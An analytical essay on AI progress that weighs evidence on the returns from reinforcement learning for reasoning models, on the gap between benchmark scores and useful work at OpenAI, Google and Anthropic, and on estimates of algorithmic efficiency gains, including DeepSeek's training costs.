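The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and that reinforcement learning became a new focus in 2024. The timing fits a series of S-curves, since OpenAI's pretraining was progressing slowly when reasoning models arrived.

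But an S-curve has a ceiling, and Epoch AI did not test any curve that levels off. Two of its eight curves could have shown a sharp slowdown, one through a downward bend in a single line and the other through a shallower separate line for reasoning models. A gradual approach to a ceiling would have been harder to detect. The straight line could be the middle of an S-curve or a lasting change of slope.

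The ECI records so far don't help to decide whether reasoning models began a second curve. The record rose by just under 15 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and at almost the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). But the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score alone could hide a 25% slowdown.

Reinforcement learning also hasn't replaced pretraining the way jet engines replaced propellers. A reasoning model still needs a base model, as in Ge and colleagues' S-curve model, so better pretraining could keep reasoning models improving after the gains from reinforcement learning start to level off.

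### The case that returns will soon run out

Ord argues that the early gains took little computation only because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in computation per answer, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning or 100 times as much computation per answer. In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

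By this estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as much text. How worthwhile that increase is depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer already uses. The table extends Ord's arithmetic.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training computation (pretraining = 1) | Total after ten times as much reinforcement learning | Increase in total |
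|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. In his October essay, he expected one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. In the November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two", meaning a further increase of 10 or 100 times.

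He also estimates that matching a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This figure is less reliable because it combines the slopes from OpenAI's charts with estimates of how computation per answer trades off against training, one of which comes from a study of board games.

If reinforcement learning becomes too expensive, developers can still let models work for longer, but they pay for that every time someone uses the model. METR's charts of time horizon against cost suggest that this approach also has a limit. A human engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, so the human line keeps rising, but Ord points out that each AI agent's time horizon eventually stalls however much anyone spends. He also expects returns to worsen once a model's working no longer fits in its context window, the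 amount of text it can use at once, because the model then has to continue from summaries.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that most gains from reinforcement learning come with longer answers, and that adding computation per answer is often the better choice for tasks a model can already solve. But it adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before, however long they reasoned, and that comparing slopes on one test leaves out this gain.

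It objects that Ord's slopes rest on a few points from charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. The missing numbers are less of a problem than they seem, because Ord's November version includes a labelled copy of the o1 chart, which confirms that both lines cover a 100-fold range. The shortage of data is more serious. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether only the amount of reinforcement learning changed between o1 and o3, and Ord inferred the tenfold increase for GPT-5 from the trend he was trying to confirm.

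Epoch AI also expects better training methods to make the line steeper. Khatri and colleagues' method, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of the common method GRPO on comparable tests, though those tests used far less computation than OpenAI does. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold. OpenAI had little reason to look for such savings early on, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost.

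Newer models can also reach a given level of ability with shorter answers. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for a similar score that December. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta penalised its model Muse Spark for excessive reasoning during training. The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly too. This helps people who want last year's abilities more than it helps developers attempting something new, since harder tasks usually need more steps.

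### What controlled experiments show

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. The share of held-out mathematics problems it solved, R, followed an S-curve in the computation used, C:

R = R₀ + (K − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, K is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation that brings half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

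With B at about 2, as in the best recipe, a run has made half of its possible gain at C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. So a run with a fixed model and fixed problems can go from half its gain to nearly all of it with a tenfold increase in compute. The ceiling in the comparison of recipes was 61%, well short of the test's maximum.

But the ceiling rose when the researchers changed the setup. More precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 52% to 61%. Training in larger batches also raised it, as did allowing longer answers, though longer answers slowed early progress. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and beat the small model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's curves rose over a 10,000-fold range, so the company was probably changing some of these things as it scaled up. If so, its steady line came from a series of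 smaller S-curves.

How far the ceiling can move may depend on whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only makes a model use existing ones more reliably. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training by giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. That many attempts can reveal rare abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024.

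In mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. They had become more reliable but had lost some rare successes. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, one model's first-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its score within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

The researchers also sorted that model's solutions by strategy. After training, the model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that the base model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might have found those strategies with more attempts, so this doesn't prove that they were new.

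*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide based on small training runs, says that a run usually levels off when it has reinforced nearly everything the base model could already do on a task. If that also holds for the largest models, how far reasoning can improve depends heavily on pretraining. Khatri and colleagues' result with the larger model also suggests this.

### Whether returns fell in 2026

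Cheng and colleagues tested this directly, though on a small scale. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of computation to each of two training runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the computation. The two fits were often almost identical over the fitted range. Beyond it, the run using only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run using mathematics and code levelled off.

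Meta reported in April 2026 that Muse Spark's success on its training problems grew in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps. Its accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks it hadn't trained on. This is evidence against a general plateau, but it comes from a product announcement. Logarithmic growth also means that each equal gain takes several times as many training steps as the last.

Comparing OpenAI's main models roughly separates the effects of reinforcement learning from those of pretraining, because OpenAI's released base models changed little before 2026, apart from GPT-4.5. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and leaves out the Pro versions.

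| Models | Period | ECI gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to o1 | September to December 2024 | 6.9 | 26 |
| o1 to o3 | December 2024 to April 2025 | 4.4 | 13 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | April to August 2025 | 2.9 | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | August to December 2025 | 3.3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2025 to July 2026 | 7.8 | 13 |

We'd expect this pattern if returns to reinforcement learning were falling during 2025 and better pretraining then made up some of the difference. The evidence is weak, because most of these scores are uncertain by one to three points either way and the first row compares a preview with a finished model. Even so, the fall within 2025 is a reason to doubt that the steady 14 points a year came from reinforcement learning alone.

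If reinforcement learning had kept growing tenfold about every four months, as Ord thinks it did from o1 to GPT-5, companies would have reached his limit of a 100-fold increase by spring 2026. Neither the ECI up to June nor METR's time horizons up to November shows the slowdown that would have followed if nothing else had improved. Companies may have increased reinforcement learning more slowly, found better methods or relied more on pretraining, but we can't tell which from public data.

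I would therefore call reasoning training a second curve, in the sense that it is a new method whose individual runs level off. Its ceiling at the leading companies is unknown. OpenAI could help others estimate that ceiling by publishing how much reinforcement learning each of its 2025 models received, since most of them had base models with similar log-perplexity.

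## Whether higher test scores mean more useful work

The evidence for progress in reasoning models comes mostly from tests rather than from the finished work employers pay for. Test scores can level off while models keep getting more useful, and they can also rise sharply on tasks that don't resemble anyone's job.

### Why percentage scores flatten

Scores on a test that starts out too hard and ends up too easy follow an S-curve even if ability rises steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a logistic formula to link a model's score to the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. Suppose that α, the steepness in that formula, is 1, and that ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year. The table gives the scores on an easy test, with a difficulty of 3, and a hard one, with a difficulty of 8.

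| Year | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2 | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 73.1% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 6 | 95.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 99.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.9% | 88.1% |

The score on the easy test rises by 46 points between years 2 and 4. Between years 6 and 8 it rises by only 4 points, while the score on the hard test rises by 38. When the score is s, a small gain in ability raises it at a rate of s(1 − s) per unit of ability, which is 25 points per unit at 50% and less than 5 at 95%.

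Analysts can remove the bend by converting the score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). In this example the log-odds equal ability minus difficulty, so if ability rises in a straight line, the log-odds do too. The conversion works badly near a perfect score, where one question can change the log-odds a lot.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Ordinary people can solve the puzzles, but leading models scored about 3% in May 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95%, which it measured itself. ARC Prize measured the scores in between, for xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

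| Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3% | −3.5 |
| July 2025 | 16% | −1.7 |
| December 2025 | 53% | 0.1 |
| February 2026 | 77% | 1.2 |
| September 2026 | 95% | 2.9 |

The log-odds rose by about 0.51 a month up to December 2025 and by 0.31 a month after that, but this apparent slowdown of about 40% depends on too few puzzles to mean much. A full set has 120 puzzles, so a score of 95% leaves only six unsolved. There is no particular reason to think that five of those six have faulty answers, but if they did, the real maximum would be about 96%, and measuring every score against that maximum would change the two rates to 0.52 and 0.50.

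The flat top therefore shows that ARC-AGI-2 has little room left to separate the best models, and is almost no evidence of whether they are still improving. The rise in scores is also hard to interpret, because the puzzles have exact answers that a program can check, which suits reasoning training, and developers had well over a year to practise on similar ones. A model that goes from 3% to 95% has plainly learned to do something new, but the new skill may be fairly narrow.

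### Task lengths at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also observe their agents (models that use tools and carry out several steps on their own) doing work the company needs. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam used records of such work in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. From the Epoch Capabilities Index, he infers task lengths of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. By his estimate, the forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

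In September, OpenAI explained that it had used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and it estimated how long each task would have taken a person rather than timing anyone. Success rates generally rose from January to July, though people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

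The company's November report uses an updated method and counts only tasks that agents finished without help, so the two reports don't form one continuous series. According to Naam, Google's figures cover a single period, so they can't show a trend.

Naam's figure of 16 minutes is also higher than OpenAI's own data imply, because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, neither of which shows a weakness in the model.

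The adjustment is reasonable, and it affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's March figures suggest that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible for anyone. To reach 80% overall, an agent then has to complete 94% of the others, which raises the odds it needs from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. This shortens its 80% horizon by 75%, but its 50% horizon by only 30%. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, the agent couldn't reach 80% at any task length.

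OpenAI's published success rates also allow a rough check on the trend. The table shows the results of fitting a curve like METR's, which relates success to the logarithm of the time a human takes, through the middle of each band.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
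| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The same records can therefore support a conclusion of rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate chosen.

The 80% estimates are much less reliable because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have risen to 36 minutes despite the worse results, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. The 50% horizon would have changed by only about ten minutes. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore partly luck.

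### Whether the records support his conclusion

Naam says the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as Naam assumes, horizons should have grown about 3.8-fold between March and October. The horizons in the table grew more slowly than that at both success rates, so the gap does seem to be widening. The difference is modest at the 50% success rate, though, and both the index and the horizons are rising fast.

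Part of the gap's size comes from whose work was timed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* timed people who had relevant expertise but were new to the particular task, and someone who works on a codebase every day can be much quicker. Naam cites estimates that this could account for a factor of up to ten. At the full factor of ten, his 33-fold gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold.

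The remainder probably reflects how tidy the tests are. Most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, as Lee points out, whereas tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, and it may be unclear what needs doing. METR and the *AI 2027* team had largely accepted this before Naam wrote. By his own account, METR understood the problem and was working on it, and the *AI 2027* team had said that benchmark times and real times might differ a great deal. His criticism applies better to people who take a 16-hour horizon to mean that a model can do any two days' work.

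Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmark. The gap would be a delay as long as the horizon at work keeps growing, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it does.

These figures cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and their choices changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the rise in success doesn't separate improvement in the models from other changes. A change in the mix of tasks could have a large effect. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models for users). If a fifth of delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving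 code, agents would succeed 36% of the time. Doubling the share of monitoring would raise that to 47%, even if the agents hadn't improved at either kind of task.

Success rates can also be biased downward, because people give agents harder work as they come to trust them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first part of 2026. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

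METR has the same problem to a lesser degree. When it added tasks to its set in January, it said the new ones probably reflected a slightly different trend. METR's tasks stay fixed between updates, but OpenAI's change every month, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 23% to 46% comes from improvement in the models, which could be less than half of the rise or greater than all of it.

### Reliability

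Gary Marcus's objection to METR's chart doesn't depend on any of these adjustments. In a May 2026 article, he pointed out that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He said there were no data for success rates of 95% or 99%, and that generative AI's main weakness had always been unreliability. He also thought the techniques behind the gains probably work best in areas such as programming and mathematics, where formal checks apply.

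He is right that success rates like these are far too low for work that nobody checks. A project that needs 20 tasks in a row to go right would succeed about 1% of the time if each task had an 80% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each had a 99% chance. Even the 79% that OpenAI reports for monitoring training runs would be poor if a missed fault ruined an expensive run.

How much reliability people need depends on the cost of checking. Suppose that a task takes a person T hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes c hours, and that the person does the task over whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

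c + (1 − p)T

The agent saves time whenever its success rate, p, is greater than c/T, the time needed to check its work divided by the time a person needs to do the task. For a four-hour task that takes half an hour to check, a success rate of 12.5% breaks even, and a rate of 50% cuts the expected time to two and a half hours. If checking takes three hours, the same 50% rate raises the expected time to five hours. An agent can therefore save time long before it is reliable, but only on work that is quick to check.

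This assumes that the check catches every mistake. According to TechRadar, work that OpenAI's agents seemed to have finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. A plausible wrong answer can therefore cause more trouble than an obvious failure.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a favourable case because some proofs are easy to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. Many came with formal versions, which a computer program can check step by step. A model that fails at most problems can still be useful here because the program rejects faulty proofs. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

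Mathematicians need to read the manuscripts that lack formal proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release, because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more that day and made further fixes later in the month.

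Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because it counts only the mistakes that someone had found within a day. Specialists would need much longer than the few weeks they had that autumn to review hundreds of research papers carefully. The results with formal proofs deserve much more confidence than the others.

Even if only a small share of the models' proofs of open problems were correct, it would be hard to argue that their ability had plateaued. Open problems have no published answers to memorise, and OpenAI's models had only recently begun to solve the ones the company gave them. A familiar test that models already nearly pass can't provide such evidence. But the results don't refute Marcus, who expected the greatest gains where formal verification is possible.

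Agents can still do poorly at work that has no clear check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment based on two unpublished AI papers. The original authors wrote down their research questions, and agents got six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats.

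Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. *AI as Normal Technology* also concedes that reviewers might favour their own approach. Still, the weaknesses are informative because they concern judgement. An agent that gets better at well-defined tasks might still abandon a good idea on its first day.

Earlier results from science show a similar pattern. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports that the best models reached 93% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, but scored below 20% on replicating published astrophysics papers. On another test that involves working with scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for people with PhDs.

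In October 2026, staff at Epoch AI tried to measure the gap between test scores and useful work by testing models on their own recurring tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They judged the models by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%. In a colleague's earlier trial, AI had failed every task, and he had expected this to change by the end of the decade. The two trials used different tasks, so they can't be compared to get a rate of progress. A score of 65% also doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job, since a report that is two-thirds right may still be unusable.

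### Slow gains in firms' output

Hong and colleagues say that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They attribute the gap partly to the tests, which favour tasks that are easy to grade and which developers sometimes train for. But OpenAI's records and the mathematical results suggest that the models have also improved at real work, so at least part of the gap must come from how firms use them.

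OpenAI is a useful case because it has early access to its models and a strong motive to use them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. But runtime measures activity, and the output that matters most at OpenAI is better models. OpenAI's internal index rose by 16.4 points a year, not much faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best models generally. The two indices use different tests, so the comparison is loose, but progress clearly didn't speed up anything like elevenfold.

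A simple calculation explains why it might not. If agents take over a fraction f of the work and do it instantly, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

Automating 20% of the work makes a process 1.25 times as fast, automating half makes it twice as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Most of the speedup comes when little human work remains, so a firm's output can rise slowly while test scores rise most steeply, then rise faster after the scores have flattened. If people spend half of the saved time checking the automated work, automating half of the work makes the process only 1.33 times as fast.

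OpenAI made the same point about its own research in a September report, predicting that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Choosing ideas seems to be one of these tasks. Infobae reports that the company's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex.

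Evidence from Anthropic is more favourable to AI's usefulness. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with its rivals, and growth in spending may explain much of the rest.

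Elsewhere, a long delay between higher test scores and more useful work would be normal. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. They took about another two decades to reach half, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had rearranged factories around them. Electric motors improved throughout, but factory output in 1900 was a poor measure of how well they worked because adoption was slow.

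The comparison doesn't prove that AI will follow the same path, because a technology that never becomes useful also produces little output at first. For programming, mathematics and routine research support, the evidence favours a delay over a plateau, because success at real work was still rising in late 2026. For research judgement and other work that is hard to check, there are too few repeated measurements to tell which it is. A company could test this by keeping a few hundred finished assignments, including the messy ones, and giving the same set to every new model.

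## How cheaper training and running of models extends progress

Cost limits how much people can use AI models and how strong a model a developer can train. A cheaper training method lets a developer reach the same ability for less money, or train a stronger model for the same money. Progress could therefore continue even if spending on chips stopped growing. Its pace would depend on how quickly efficiency improves, which estimates put at anywhere from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

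### Effective compute

If reaching a given level of performance took 300 units of computation last year and takes 100 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. This measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year.

Epoch AI has estimated that the physical computation used to train the largest language models grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. Broad measures of ability tend to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the share of progress that comes from efficiency is

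log 3 / log 15 = 0.48 / 1.18 = 0.41

If physical computation stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling every year, progress would continue at about 40% of its previous pace. Effective compute would double every seven and a half months instead of every three.

Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale became the Epoch Capabilities Index, provide a check that doesn't start from the threefold figure. They described a model's capability, C, as

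C = k ln F + b

where F is its training computation, k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year, while capability as a whole rose by 0.55. Efficiency alone would therefore have kept 54% of the pace, although the range of 0.1 to 0.5 units allows anything from 18% to 91%.

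Both calculations assume that efficiency would go on improving at the same rate without more computation, which is the most doubtful part.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

The best-known case of cheap training is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its technical report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, calculated from the total hours its chips ran and an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

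| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Refinement after pretraining | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with American companies' entire budgets.

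Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is a fairer comparison. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train it, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and V3 did at least as well on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Almost all of the reduction in computation came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but a routing step selects about 37 billion of them for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion for every token. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so V3 needed about a twelfth of the operations.

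Some of DeepSeek's other techniques made each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. These techniques reduce costs but don't count as algorithmic efficiency in the sense used here. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses what the model stores about earlier text, which mostly saves memory when people use the model.

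R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. This produced R1-Zero, which reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable worked examples before applying reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples. It trained V3's base model on these and other material, then applied more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later put the cost of this work at about $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

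DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors worried that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips.

### What developers did with the savings

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against that conclusion the same month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought more intelligent models are so valuable that companies put all the money they save through efficiency into training better ones, limited only by how much they have. Cheaper training would then increase spending on chips.

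Amodei also thought V3 was roughly on trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his guess that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. At that rate, ten months of progress would cut a training cost of $20–30 million to $6–9 million, not far above DeepSeek's figure. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter limits on chip exports to China, so he was not a neutral judge.

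Later events mostly support his prediction about spending. DeepSeek used more computation to train its next generation of models. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report by Magic, a company that builds coding models, puts the training of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, almost three times the figure for V3.

Magic's own work follows the same pattern. The company says it matched that base model's ability to predict text with about 50 times less computation, for around $0.5 million, and then immediately trained a model with ten times as much computation. These are Magic's own measurements, and it prioritized code and AI research over subjects such as local news. Although the cheaper model matched the base model at predicting text, it solved only 31% of a set of competition problems after a short run of reinforcement learning. The finished DeepSeek V4 Pro, which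 had probably received far more reinforcement learning, solved 65%, and Magic's larger model solved 72%.

GPT-5 is a partial exception. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI made a stronger model without a larger training run. Amodei's claim that companies use all of the savings this way is also too strong, because they sell small, cheap models to people who don't need the best one.

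### Why the estimates differ

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Older research on image recognition found similar rates. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. An earlier study had estimated a doubling time of 16 months.

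Estimates of how much newer algorithms have contributed to progress can depend on the level of performance that researchers choose as a target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an old method can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so newer algorithms seem to have contributed little. The old method might need an almost unlimited amount of computation to reach a hard target, and then newer algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

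Higher estimates usually come from newer models and count more kinds of improvement. Ho and colleagues' figures for b and k imply about sixfold a year, but their range runs from 1 to 50. The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. For each level of ability, the paper takes the models that had reached that level with the least computation so far, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold.

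Those figures describe catching up with a level that someone else has already reached. Followers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers, but neither helps the leader go further. A single model can also change the estimate greatly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the computation. Repeating that gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million.

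Statistical studies avoid such extremes but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. If the developers with the most chips also have the best algorithms, the study can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. Epoch AI's newsletter says the true rate of growth might therefore be as much as nine times slower. Its author, who worked on the original study, now guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

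Controlled experiments give the lowest figures. In the experiments described earlier, Patel and Han found that data and recipes together produced a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. Multiplying the two separate gains would have given 44-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from the main known inventions. Both studies used small models and did not include reasoning training.

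The last column of the table repeats the 40% calculation for each estimate, with physical computation growing fivefold a year until it stops.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year | Pace kept without more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy tests | 1.57 times | 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main inventions, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 times | 32% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3 times | 41% |
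| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6 times | 53% |
| Epoch AI, guess | All training | 10 times | 59% |
| MIRI, median | Catching up | 16 times | 63% |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up | 60 times | 72% |

The highest estimate of the yearly efficiency gain is nearly 40 times the lowest, but estimates of how much of the current pace of progress would continue without more chips vary only about threefold. The disagreement therefore matters more for predicting how soon a small company could copy today's best model than for predicting how fast the leading companies would advance without more chips.

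### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the threefold trend, which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main improvements and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. At the smallest scale, all the changes they tested together cut the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to a factor of 76.

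They think most of the missing gain depends on scale. A modern transformer (the design behind most current language models) needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM, the older design, to reach a fairly high loss. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times less. Suppose that the reducible loss falls in proportion to F^(−p) for the new design and F^(−q) for the old one, where F is computation. Setting the two losses equal gives

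efficiency gain ∝ F^(p/q − 1)

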